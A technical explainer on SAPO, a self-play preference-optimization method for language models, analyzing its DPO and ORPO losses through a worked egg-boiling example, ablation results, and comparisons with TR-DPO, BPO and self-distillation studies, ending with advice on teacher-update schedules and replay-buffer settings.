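| Training length | Four epochs (passes over the dataset) |
| Rejected responses per prompt | One |
| Maximum prompt length | 1,792 tokens |
| Maximum length of prompt and response together | 2,048 tokens |

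A 256-token segment is long compared with many responses, so many SAPO pairs consist of a shared opening followed by two different endings. In a response shorter than 256 tokens, B always runs to the end. In a 400-token response where the cut can fall anywhere, C contains text only if the cut falls in the first 144 tokens, which happens about 36% of the time.

The buffer is small compared with the dataset. If every new pair enters the buffer, one epoch adds about 7,600 pairs, so a pair stays for roughly a quarter of an epoch. The teacher is close to the policy. With a decay of 0.5, the current policy makes up half of the teacher's average right after an update, and the policy from two steps earlier makes up a quarter. Weights from ten steps earlier make up less than 2%.

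### A worked example

Suppose the dataset contains the question "How long should I boil an egg to get a firm yolk?" and the answer "Lower the egg into boiling water. Leave it there for eleven minutes. The yolk will be firm all the way through." To keep the example short, let B be one sentence long and the cut fall after the first sentence.

The teacher reads the question and A ("Lower the egg into boiling water.") and writes B′: "Leave it there for four minutes." Adding C gives the rejected response: "Lower the egg into boiling water. Leave it there for four minutes. The yolk will be firm all the way through." The pair goes into the buffer, and the oldest pair drops out.

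Some steps later, a batch happens to include this pair. The DPO version of SAPO refreshes its reference model from the teacher at intervals, so by now the policy and the reference assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Suppose their log-probabilities are as follows:

| Segment | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in either response | −6.0 | −6.4 | +0.4 |
| B ("eleven minutes") | −7.0 | −7.5 | +0.5 |
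| C after B | −8.1 | −8.2 | +0.1 |
| B′ ("four minutes") | −5.2 | −5.0 | −0.2 |
| C after B′ | −10.4 | −10.2 | −0.2 |

The chosen response has a total log-ratio of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.0, and the rejected one has 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1, the sigmoid is about 0.525 and the loss is about 0.64. The policy still barely distinguishes the two responses, so the pair gets a weight of about 0.475, close to the starting value of 0.5. The update makes "eleven" slightly more probable after "Leave it there for" and "four" slightly less probable.

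The teacher's weights then move toward the policy's. If a weight is 0.80 in the teacher and 0.84 in the policy, a decay of 0.5 gives the teacher a new value of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.82. The same calculation applies to every other weight, and the updated teacher writes the next batch of segments. If the teacher has learned to write "eleven minutes" by the time this question comes up again, B′ will be identical to B, and the pair will provide no training signal for DPO.

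If the teacher had written "Keep it there for twelve minutes," which is equally sound advice, the policy would still have learned to avoid it.

### What the loss trains in each segment

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it splits into one term for each segment. With $\ell(S\,|\,\cdot)$ as the log-ratio of segment $S$ given the text before it, the two totals in the DPO loss are

$$\Delta_w = \ell(A|x) + \ell(B|x,A) + \ell(C|x,A,B),$$

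$$\Delta_l = \ell(A|x) + \ell(B'|x,A) + \ell(C|x,A,B').$$

The loss depends only on their difference:

$$\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \big[\ell(B|x,A) - \ell(B'|x,A)\big] + \big[\ell(C|x,A,B) - \ell(C|x,A,B')\big].$$

The term for A cancels, and so does its gradient, because the same tokens follow the same text in both responses, which makes the term the same function of the policy's weights. In the example, leaving out A changes the totals from 1.0 and 0 to 0.6 and −0.4, but the difference is still 1.0. DPO therefore doesn't train the policy to write A, which only supplies the context for what follows.

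The cancellation continues past A until the first token where the responses differ. B and B′ both begin with "Leave it there for," so those words cancel too.

C has the same words in both responses, but it doesn't cancel because the text before it differs. "The yolk will be firm all the way through" is natural after "eleven minutes" but odd after "four minutes." In the example, C accounts for 0.3 of the total difference of 1.0.

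This is sometimes useful. For example, lowering the probability of a false claim about a four-minute egg helps the policy keep its answers consistent. But C was never meant to follow B′, and a 256-token replacement can stop mid-sentence. The policy can then lower the loss by learning that C is an abrupt continuation, which is weak evidence of the quality of B′.

More seriously, training on C can make the good response less probable. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), analyzes almost exactly this kind of pair. (This Yuan is not the first author of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.) The paper considers two responses that differ in one token in the middle, and assumes that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one. In a simplified model, one DPO step leaves the probabilities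 of the tokens before the difference unchanged, but makes the chosen token more probable and the tokens after it in the chosen response less probable.

DPO causes the last effect by pushing the probability of C up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The downward push is stronger because C is less probable in the rejected response, and less probable tokens have larger gradients. The contexts are so similar that an update to one carries over to the other, so C becomes less probable in both.

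To gauge the size of this effect, suppose the policy considers "eleven" and "four" equally likely. In the units of Yuan and colleagues' formula, one step raises the log-probability of "eleven" by 1. Suppose also that a later token has a probability of 90% after "eleven" and 70% after "four," with only one alternative in each case. The same step lowers that token's log-probability in the chosen response by 0.04. Twenty-five such tokens cancel the gain, and any more make the chosen response less probable than before. Real SAPO pairs usually differ in many tokens, each of which can bring a gain, and the influence of B on later text fades, so the chosen response could become either more or less probable.

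Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative," DPO made the correct answer more probable. When both answers continued with the same words, the correct one became less probable, and its probability fell more steeply when the shared ending was longer. On a summarization dataset with two larger models, DPO mostly lowered the probability of both responses. Losses with an added term for the likelihood of the chosen response raised that likelihood instead.

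Such a term is the usual remedy. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a targeted version for extracting structured records from text, where a correct and an incorrect output can share nearly all their formatting. The added term applies only to important tokens on which the policy has low confidence. The rejected outputs in *TAB-PO* contain mistakes that experts had noted or that the fine-tuned model made on validation data, whereas SAPO cuts at random, and B′ may be a real mistake, a harmless paraphrase or even an improvement.

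*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally that DPO penalizes every token in the rejected response, including the correct ones. In a SAPO pair, this objection applies to C and to the part of B′ after the first difference, but not to A, where an equal upward push offsets the penalty. The method compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradients of chosen responses and weakens the penalty most where they align. Using fixed pairs, it beat standard DPO by about one point on average over 11 benchmarks.

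This weighting would also stop A from cancelling out in SAPO. The formula gives each rejected token a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The downward push on A would therefore only partly offset the upward one, so the policy would train lightly on A as well. That may be harmless or even helpful, but it makes the method more like supervised fine-tuning.

### How ORPO changes the result

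The ORPO version of SAPO has an SFT term that trains the policy on the whole chosen response, including A and C, which gives it the kind of protection that the DPO version lacks.

The odds-ratio term also cancels A only approximately. Hong and colleagues derive its gradient, which weights the gradient of each response's average log-probability by $1/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the average per-token probability. The two contributions from A are equal only if the responses have the same length and the same $P$. Both responses in the egg example have 24 tokens, if each word and period counts as one. $P$ is about 0.415 for the chosen response and 0.407 for the rejected one, which gives weights of 1.71 and 1.69, so about 1.4% of A's upward push remains.

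The small size of the odds-ratio term matters more. Yin and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.05. In the example, the term's push on the chosen response comes to

$$0.05 \times 0.49 \times 1.71 \approx 0.04,$$

where 0.49 measures how far the policy still is from separating the pair. The SFT term's push has a size of 1 on the same scale. The comparison with the rejected response therefore supplies only about 4% as much push as ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen one. The share grows as the model becomes more confident, since $1/(1-P)$ rises, but at $P = 0.7$ it would still be only about 8%.

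Hong and colleagues intended this imbalance, and describe ORPO as combining a weak penalty on rejected responses with a strong signal from chosen ones. SAPO's teacher and buffer affect only the rejected responses, so in its ORPO version they influence training only through a small part of the loss.

### Does the loop make training more stable?

Yin and colleagues give three reasons to expect stable training. The teacher changes less from step to step than the policy does, so one bad update has less effect on the next rejected responses. The buffer mixes recent pairs with older ones, and the counters stop any pair from dominating. The pairs should also become harder over time, because the rejected responses differ plainly from the chosen ones early in training and resemble them more closely later. Yin and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples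 before hard ones, and cite Curry-DPO, a method that orders its pairs by difficulty.

The evidence comes from ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time. All of them use Llama-3-8B and the ORPO loss.

| Version | Open LLM Leaderboard | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 |
| On-policy generation | 65.97 | 36.73 | 7.49 |
| Whole responses instead of segments | 67.18 | 52.00 | 7.32 |
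| 128-token segments | 67.05 | 50.93 | 7.15 |
| 64-token segments | 66.70 | 51.67 | 7.14 |
| Four rejected responses per prompt | 67.20 | 47.50 | 7.24 |
| Eight rejected responses per prompt | 66.95 | 47.97 | 7.33 |

On-policy generation, in which the current policy writes the rejected responses, did much worse on IFEval and somewhat worse on the leaderboard. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the volatility of on-policy sampling, because both the model and its data keep shifting. The on-policy model scored 0.04 higher on MT-Bench, which doesn't fit that explanation, but a difference that small on 80 questions means little.

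The IFEval gap of almost 14 points is too large to come from the choice of test prompts, since a score near 50% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. But Yin and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the score varies between training runs with different random seeds.

The 14-point gap might change a lot if the runs were repeated. Both versions train on the same good responses with the same SFT term, and only the rejected responses differ. The gap would therefore have to come from a part of the loss that carries a few percent of the push, from variation between runs, or from another difference in the setup. A real effect is possible, since small pushes can add up over four epochs. But ordinary ORPO on the dataset's fixed pairs scored 49.69, almost the same as SAPO. The on-policy run is the outlier, so it would be the first one to repeat.

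Even if the gap is real, the ablation can't show whether the teacher or the buffer caused it, because Yin and colleagues compare on-policy sampling only with the two together. The buffer seems more likely given the settings. With a decay of 0.5 and an update every two steps, the teacher is only a few updates behind the policy and probably generates very similar text, whereas the buffer can return pairs from a quarter of an epoch earlier. Separating the two effects would require running the policy and the teacher each with and without a buffer, and repeating all four combinations several times.

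This comparison doesn't support the argument about difficulty. If the model's responses come closer to the chosen ones as it improves, they also do so with on-policy generation. The buffer only delays the change, by at most a quarter of an epoch with these settings. Yin and colleagues also don't measure whether the pairs become harder. They could have tracked the similarity between B and B′, or the share of pairs that the policy already orders correctly.

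Other work gives some support to mixing old and new responses. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tested SPIN's practice of taking rejected responses from the last two models instead of only the latest. Using Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and a version of SPIN that also penalizes drift from the base model, they concluded that the mixture was needed. Drawing equally from all previous models also looked promising from the third round on.

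Alami and colleagues' mixture is closer to a test of a replay buffer than of an averaged teacher, because each response comes from one earlier model. SAPO's teacher averages the weights of many earlier versions and generates responses as a single model. The mixture also covers a much longer time scale, since its models are whole training rounds apart and SAPO's buffer spans a fraction of an epoch.

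On-policy generation isn't always unstable. Guo and colleagues' online model kept improving after offline DPO began to overfit. In their method, a judge ranks the responses, so the policy doesn't automatically learn to avoid its own latest output. If on-policy SAPO is unstable, its fixed assumption about which response is better may be part of the reason.

### Segments and the number of rejected responses

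Rewriting whole responses instead of segments made little difference. The leaderboard average fell by 0.18 points and MT-Bench by 0.13, while IFEval rose by 1.6. Yin and colleagues suggest that a whole new response can follow the prompt's instructions more freely, but may be of lower quality. The differences are small enough to be noise, and the main reason to use segments is that they take less time to generate.

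Longer segments steadily raised the leaderboard average and improved MT-Bench, mainly on the second turn, where the score rose from 6.70 with 64 tokens to 7.14 with 256. The IFEval score, however, fell from 51.67 to 50.39. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 showed no trend, at 10.8% with 64 tokens, 9.1% with 128 and 9.7% with 256. Hong and colleagues report standard errors of about one point for similar models on that benchmark. Yin and colleagues conclude that 256 tokens is best, but they tested no longer segments, so the best length could be greater.

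Based on the analysis of C, one possible reason to prefer long segments is that they produce fewer pairs with long shared endings, where DPO can make the good response less probable. In a 400-token response with a random cut, a 64-token segment leaves some text for C about 84% of the time, compared with 36% for a 256-token segment. The ORPO loss in these experiments should counter most of the drop in probability, so this explanation would be more convincing if the DPO version showed the same pattern.

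Using four or eight rejected responses per prompt lowered the leaderboard average slightly and IFEval by 2 to 3 points, which Yin and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose slightly in both cases. But if each rejected response is stored as a separate pair and the buffer still holds 2,000 pairs, eight responses per prompt leave room for only 250 different prompts, and each batch becomes less varied. A fair test would enlarge the buffer in proportion.

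Training for more epochs raised IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores but lowered the leaderboard average. Yin and colleagues link the drop to overfitting and to an "alignment tax," a loss of general ability during preference training. They chose four epochs because the MT-Bench score peaked there. They also report SAPO's results on MT-Bench, so those scores are probably slightly inflated. A developer choosing the number of epochs for a new dataset should use different prompts from those used to report results.

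## Setting how fast the teacher follows the model

The decay and the number of steps between teacher updates control how closely SAPO's teacher follows the policy. Yin and colleagues report results for one combination, a decay of 0.5 with an update every two steps. Other papers have varied the equivalent settings in related methods, but some give a decay, some the share given to new weights, and some a copying interval. Converting each schedule to the average age of the teacher's weights, in training steps, makes them comparable.

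### The average age of a teacher

Let $\theta_t$ be the policy's weights after step $t$, $\phi_t$ the teacher's weights and $d$ the decay. For a teacher that updates at every step, applying the update rule from SAPO's loop repeatedly gives

$$\phi_t = (1-d)\,\big[\theta_t + d\,\theta_{t-1} + d^2\,\theta_{t-2} + \dots\big].$$

The policy from $k$ steps ago has a share of $(1-d)\,d^k$, so the average age is

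$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,(1-d)\,d^k = \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

A decay of 0.96 gives the contributions to the teacher an average age of 24 steps, and a decay of 0.5 gives an average of 1 step. SAPO updates its teacher only every second step, so just after an update the contributions are 0, 2, 4 and more steps old, and their average age is 2. The average rises to 3 one step later and returns to 2 at the next update.

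Some methods copy the policy into the teacher every $M$ steps and freeze it in between, instead of averaging. The teacher's age then rises from 0 to $M-1$ and averages $(M-1)/2$. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to pair a copy every 50 steps (average age 24.5) with a decay of 0.96 (average age 24). The paper on online AI feedback has a different Guo as first author.

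The formula for the EMA assumes a long run. The teacher starts as a copy of the initial policy. After $t$ updates, those initial weights still make up a share $d^t$ of the teacher, and the average age is $d(1-d^t)/(1-d)$. The correction for a short run becomes negligible within a few updates when the decay is 0.5, but it is large when the decay is 0.9999, because the initial weights still make up 96% of the teacher after 400 steps.

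A teacher's age also determines how well it filters out a bad update. If one batch pushes the policy in a harmful direction and the change persists, SAPO's teacher absorbs 94% of it within four updates, or about eight steps. A teacher with a decay of 0.96 at every step absorbs only 28% in that time. SAPO's teacher therefore delays a bad update briefly but does little to smooth it out.

Two steps may also change the policy very little. Yin and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, while Guo and colleagues train at 10⁻⁵, 20 times higher. Common optimizers rescale the gradient, so the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. If SAPO's DPO version uses the same rate as the DPO baseline, the distance between its teacher and its policy is about a tenth of one step in Guo and colleagues' setup.

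SAPO's training data must therefore be off-policy mainly because of the buffer. If 32 new pairs enter at each step, a buffer of 2,000 pairs covers about 62 steps, and the average pair in it is about 31 steps old. Even with 128 new pairs per step, the average age is about seven steps. A developer could probably keep the buffer, generate the rejected responses with the current policy, and get much the same training data without an averaged copy of the policy.

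### Three jobs for a delayed copy

A delayed copy can generate responses, serve as DPO's reference model, or supply targets for individual tokens. In the egg example, a copy that generates responses writes "four minutes," and the policy learns from that text. A reference model only assigns probabilities to "eleven minutes" and "four minutes," and the loss measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from them. A copy that supplies targets gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in the policy's own answer. If the copy has seen the correct answer, it may put 90% on "eleven" where the policy wrote "four," and training moves the policy's probability for "eleven" toward 90%.

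These jobs carry different risks. If SAPO's teacher starts repeating itself, the repetition goes into rejected responses, and the policy learns to avoid it. The pairs become too easy for the policy to learn much from them, but the repetition doesn't spread. If a copy that supplies targets starts repeating itself, the policy learns to repeat too, and so does the next version of the copy. A schedule that is harmless for one job can ruin training in another, so results from one job are weak evidence about the others.

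SAPO's teacher does only the first job in the ORPO version and the first two in the DPO version.

### The copy as DPO's reference

A frozen reference ties the policy to its starting point. For example, once the policy has separated a pair by a margin of 3, the gradient for that pair has a weight of about 0.05. Copying the policy into the reference sets every log-ratio to zero, which returns the margin to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the policy can move further from where it began.

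Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, argue that this reset prevents a common problem with DPO. Training often makes both the chosen and rejected responses less probable, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which may be poor. They explain this through the curvature of the loss, which contains the factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ for a margin $m$. This factor falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to about 0.045 at a margin of 3. By then the loss is nearly flat and does little to correct a policy that has begun to lose probability on good responses, but resetting the reference restores the curvature.

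TR-DPO (for "trust region") trains on a fixed dataset and either averages the policy into the reference at every step or replaces the reference with a copy of the policy at intervals. In a small artificial problem run 100 times, standard DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while both forms of TR-DPO lowered it. On summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO's win rate was 8.4 points higher than DPO's. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 9.5 points.

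Gorbatovski and colleagues compared models at equal distances from the starting model and found that the ones trained with a moving reference got higher ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. This is some evidence that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty for drift, which a smaller $\beta$ would also do. GPT-4 gave the ratings, on 150 deliberately provocative prompts, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests.

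The best settings for averaging and copying are surprisingly far apart. With averaging, a decay of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, which makes the reference no more than one step old on average. With copying, the best of six intervals from 32 to 1,024 steps was 512, which gives an average age of about 255 steps. A reference one step behind keeps every margin close to zero, so DPO hardly reduces the weight of pairs that the policy has already learned. A reference that stays fixed for 512 steps gives the margins time to grow, so the weight of those pairs falls. Both settings beat a frozen reference, so average age is a poor guide to performance, and whether the reference moves at all seems to matter more.

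Yin and colleagues compared three reference models in the DPO version of SAPO: one frozen, one periodically refreshed from the policy, and one periodically refreshed from the EMA teacher.

| Base model | Reference | Open LLM Leaderboard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Frozen | 64.45 | 44.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Copied from the policy | 64.81 | 47.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | Copied from the EMA teacher | 65.21 | 48.28 |
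| Mistral-7B | Frozen | 64.50 | 41.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Copied from the policy | 64.77 | 41.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Copied from the EMA teacher | 64.68 | 44.60 |

Both moving references beat the frozen one on both models and both benchmarks, which agrees with TR-DPO. Yin and colleagues also conclude that the smoother EMA updates made training more stable. This is doubtful because, by the age calculation, the EMA teacher is only two or three steps behind the policy, so at the same refresh interval the two moving references are almost the same model. Their IFEval scores still differ by 1.2 points on Llama and 3.1 on Mistral, most likely because of variation between training runs. Variation of that size could also account for much of the gain over the frozen reference.

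*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the reference in online training should be the model that generated the pairs. Earlier online methods drew fresh responses from the policy but still measured drift from the original SFT model. BPO replaces the generator and the reference together, at intervals ranging from every step to once in a run.

The experiments used Gemma-2B and gave every method the same number of labeled pairs. On summarization, offline DPO beat human-written summaries 72.0% of the time, on-policy DPO with a frozen reference 77.2%, and on-policy BPO 89.5%. The two on-policy methods were much closer on helpfulness (90.6% for DPO and 93.5% for BPO) and harmlessness (96.9% and 97.7%). Refreshing the generator and reference just once, partway through, reached 80.2% on summarization. Xu and colleagues also gave the online baselines a better frozen reference, and BPO still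 did better, so the quality of the reference doesn't explain the gain.

A weakness of these win rates is that the same reward model labeled the training pairs and decided the winners. A policy less tightly constrained to its starting point can fit that model's preferences more closely, including its mistakes, and its win rate would rise whether its responses improved or it only exploited those mistakes. Human ratings, or a judge not used in training, would show which had happened.

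Refreshing the reference at every step also removes the limit on drift that DPO is supposed to provide. The policy and the reference are then identical when the loss is computed, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. $\beta$ only scales the gradient, and optimizers such as Adam largely undo that scaling. The learning rate and the length of the run limit drift instead. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw instability with frequent refreshes. To reduce it, they trained five sets of LoRA weights (small add-ons to a frozen model) and merged them, and they did the same for the baselines.

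SAPO follows BPO's rule only loosely, because the rejected responses in its buffer come from older versions of the teacher, while the reference may be newer. To follow the rule more closely, a developer could store each pair's log-probabilities under the teacher that generated the rejected response and use those in the loss. But the argument for BPO would still cover only the rejected response, because the chosen one comes from the dataset and not from any version of the teacher.

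If a moving reference lets the policy drift too far, Alami and colleagues offer a compromise for self-play. They combine the previous round's model with the original base model:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y|x)^{a}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{1-a}, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

Using this reference is equivalent to penalizing drift from both models, with $a$ dividing the penalty between them. The reference is easy to compute because its log-probability is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, and the normalizing constant cancels, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The reference can then follow the policy while staying tied to the starting model.

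### The copy as a generator

The evidence is thinnest for SAPO's main use of a teacher. Yin and colleagues' on-policy ablation removes the teacher and the buffer together, so it doesn't isolate the teacher's effect. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with the interval $s$ vary the generator's age more directly, but they rank both responses with a reward signal, so the generator's text is not necessarily the rejected one.

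Alami and colleagues' mixture of past policies keeps producing old behavior, which a model with averaged weights may not. Suppose that one of four past policies made a particular mistake in 40% of its answers and the other three never did. Drawing rejected responses equally from all four puts the mistake in 10% of them, so training keeps discouraging it. A single model with the average of the four sets of weights might make the mistake at any rate, including never. Stored responses or saved past models are therefore more reliable than an averaged teacher for stopping the policy from returning to old faults. An averaged teacher is better suited to following the policy without its latest fluctuations, but it must lag further behind the policy than SAPO's does.

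### The copy as a source of targets

In 2026, research on teacher schedules has concentrated on self-distillation. The policy answers a prompt, and a teacher with similar weights computes next-token probabilities for that answer with extra information in its context, such as a worked solution. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's. The extra information gives the teacher an advantage even if its weights are no better.

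Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show the teacher an expert demonstration. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose the correct software tool call in 42% of examples without a demonstration and in all of them with one. They compared three sources of teacher weights. The frozen base model gave stable training but weaker results, because it didn't benefit from what the policy learned. Using the current policy made training diverge, because small random changes in token probabilities fed back into the targets and grew. An EMA teacher did best. The decays they tried, from 0.95 to 0.99, correspond to average weight ages of 19 to 99 steps.

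*ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026) reports the same order. The teacher is given the policy's failed attempts along with its own written diagnosis of what went wrong. On physics questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 59.8% to 64.2% with an EMA teacher. A frozen teacher gave a smaller gain, and a teacher synchronized at every step left the policy below its starting score. When the policy answers correctly at the first attempt, the teacher gets no extra information, so a synchronized teacher makes the same predictions as the policy and nothing protects the correct answer from later changes.

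Tang and colleagues' comparison between the EMA and frozen teachers is harder to interpret, because they list a decay of 0.9999 over 400 steps. If the policy moved at a steady pace, the EMA teacher would have moved only about 2% as far by the end. That makes it almost frozen too, so it is unclear why it would do noticeably better. The uncertainty in the two teachers' predictions also seems to diverge early in training, when their weights should be nearly identical. The experiment is good evidence against synchronizing the teacher at every step, but weak evidence that an EMA teacher is better than a frozen one.

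Guo and colleagues ran the widest comparison, training Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions. They give the teacher a successful answer from the policy's other attempts at the same question, or feedback on the current attempt if none of those succeeded. The scores below are the average accuracy over 16 attempts at each of 210 test questions.

| Teacher | Average age (steps) | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | Best in the 300-step run |
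|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied every step | 0 | Stopped at step 16 | Not run | Not run |
| Copied every 2 steps | 0.5 | 22.5% | Not run | Not run |
| Copied every 3 to 20 steps | 1 to 9.5 | 60–67% | Not run | Not run |
| Copied every 50 steps | 24.5 | 75.5% | 0% | 74.4% |
| EMA, decay 0.90 | 9 | 64.5% | Not run | Not run |
| EMA, decay 0.96 | 24 | 71.3% | 71.3% | 79.8% |
| Frozen at the start | Grows throughout | 69.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
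| Copied when the policy improves | Varies | Not run | 80.6% | 80.9% |

When the policy was copied into the teacher at every step, average response length passed 16,000 tokens by step 14. Copying every 50 steps gave the best score after 100 steps, but only the copy at step 50 could have contributed, since the next one came as the run ended. In the longer run, accuracy fell to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the copy at step 150, which happened while the policy's predictions were unusually uncertain. The teacher took on that unstable state all at once, the policy degenerated into repetition, and each later copy put the damaged policy back into the teacher. All six runs on chemistry and biology, with three random seeds each, collapsed. A single physics run with the same schedule finished at 67% without trouble.

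With the EMA teacher, training did not collapse, but uncertainty built up slowly and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 71.3%. Guo and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs to be completely frozen for periods of training. Their sweep only partly supports this, because accuracy did not rise steadily as the copying interval grew from 3 to 20 steps, and each result came from a single run.

Their own method copies the policy only when it passes three tests, which they check every five steps:

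1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
2. The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy.
3. The longest recent response is no more than 3.2 times the average length.

On chemistry, the policy passed the tests at steps 45, 85 and 130. After that, the average reward never rose by another 0.05, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. Removing the reward test doubled the number of copies and led to a collapse at step 218. Without the minimum wait, the policy passed 12 times and finished at 73.1%. Without the length test, it finished at 77.1%. Freezing the teacher from the 50-step schedule at step 100 gave 76.5%, so a well-timed freeze recovers part of the gain without any tests.

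In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the Kim of the coverage analysis) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 14,000 mathematics problems, with a teacher that saw full solutions. A frozen teacher did better than an EMA with a decay of 0.95, whose weights are on average 19 steps old. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite order.

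They attribute this to a loss of doubt. On 100 problems, the model used about 13,000 tokens per answer and 183 words such as "wait" and "maybe" when it worked without the solution. When it was given the solution, it used about 1,900 tokens and nine such words. Training on the teacher's targets passes this confidence to a policy that hasn't seen the solution and may need to notice its own mistakes. If the teacher's weights then follow the policy, the teacher becomes more confident still, and responses shorten further. Even the frozen teacher cut accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test, by about 40%, though it did less harm than the EMA.

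### What could reconcile the results

Training failed in all three studies that used the current policy as a source of targets. It is still unclear whether a slowly moving teacher is better than a frozen one, and the studies may disagree partly because they measured success at different points in training. In Guo and colleagues' chemistry runs, the EMA teacher scored higher than the frozen one at their best checkpoints (79.8% against 73.8%) but slightly lower at the end (71.3% against 72.5%). Shenfeld and colleagues say they report the checkpoint with the best validation score, which favors a teacher that helps early and harms later.

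Copying the policy to the teacher only when the policy improves has a smaller advantage when the methods are compared at their best checkpoints. There, it beat the EMA by 1.1 points on chemistry and by less than one point on biology, physics and tool use. Guo and colleagues picked these checkpoints by test score, which somewhat inflates every method's scores, but the small gaps suggest that saving checkpoints and stopping early would give much of the benefit.

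The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what the teacher passes on. A teacher that follows the policy amplifies the effects of training, whether good or bad. On narrow tasks like choosing a tool, answering more directly does little harm, and an updated teacher can build on progress. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions fall into only six types. Their mathematics problems are far more varied, and the competition tests require reasoning on unfamiliar problems, where doubt is useful. On these problems, a teacher that follows the policy compounds the harm of answering more directly.

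Tang and colleagues' results fit this account. They also trained on a broad set of mathematics problems, using a teacher that changed little and never saw a reference solution, and average accuracy on three competitions rose from about 63% to 66%. A direct test could train the same initial model on narrow and varied tasks, with frozen and EMA teachers for each, and compare the best and final checkpoints of each run.

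### Choosing a schedule

A developer can set a schedule in five steps.

1. **Separate the jobs.** If one copy both generates responses and serves as the reference, give each job its own schedule during testing. Otherwise, a change in the results could come from either one.

2. **Measure the gap as well as the age.** Calculate the average age, and check how much of the initial model remains if the run is short. Then compare the log-probabilities that the teacher and the policy give to the same held-out responses. If these are almost equal, the teacher is the current policy for practical purposes, whatever its decay.

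3. **Start from a setting that suits the job.** For generating rejected responses, begin with the current policy and a buffer, and add an older teacher only if it improves results. For the reference, compare a frozen model with one copied every few hundred steps, and track drift from the SFT model. For token-level targets, begin with a frozen teacher and try decays of 0.95 to 0.99 against it. Avoid the current policy.

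4. **Test for the full length of the planned run.** The best schedule at 100 steps in Guo and colleagues' sweep was the worst at 300. Use at least three random seeds, save checkpoints, and record both the best validation score and the final one.

5. **If quality falls late in training, make each copy conditional.** SAPO has no reward to watch, and DPO's loss is no substitute, because it jumps back to 0.69 whenever the policy becomes the new reference. A judge can instead compare the policy with the current teacher on held-out prompts. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a win rate of 55% is a reasonable minimum for copying. Check response lengths before each copy too, and keep the previous teacher so that a bad copy can be reversed.

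## Setting the replay buffer

SAPO's training data is old mainly because of the replay buffer, since the teacher is only a few steps behind the policy. A developer has to decide how many pairs the buffer holds, which ones it drops when full, and how likely each is to enter a batch. Each batch can also mix new responses, older ones and pairs from a fixed dataset. The ablations by Yin and colleagues don't isolate the buffer's effect, so most of the evidence on these choices comes from other methods.

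### Capacity, age and reuse

Suppose that a full buffer holds $N$ pairs. Each step adds $n$ new pairs, removes the $n$ oldest and draws $b$ pairs for training. A pair then stays for $N/n$ steps, and its average chance of selection at each step is $b/N$. The expected number of times that training uses it is

$$\frac{N}{n} \times \frac{b}{N} = \frac{b}{n}.$$

The buffer's capacity doesn't affect how often each pair is reused, which depends only on how many pairs each step draws for every pair it adds. A larger buffer does make the data older and more mixed.

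SAPO's buffer holds 2,000 pairs, enough for about a quarter of its 7,600 prompts. If we assume a batch size of 64, so that each step adds 64 pairs and draws 64, a pair stays in the buffer for about 31 of the 119 steps in an epoch, and training uses it about once. Under that assumption, the buffer delays and mixes data more than it reuses it. The table compares this setting with some alternatives.

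| Capacity | Added per step | Drawn per step | Lifetime (steps) | Average age (steps) | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (no real buffer) | 64 | 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2,000 (SAPO) | 64 | 64 | 31 | 15 | 1 |
| 7,600 | 64 | 64 | 119 | 59 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 64 | 125 | 62 | 4 |

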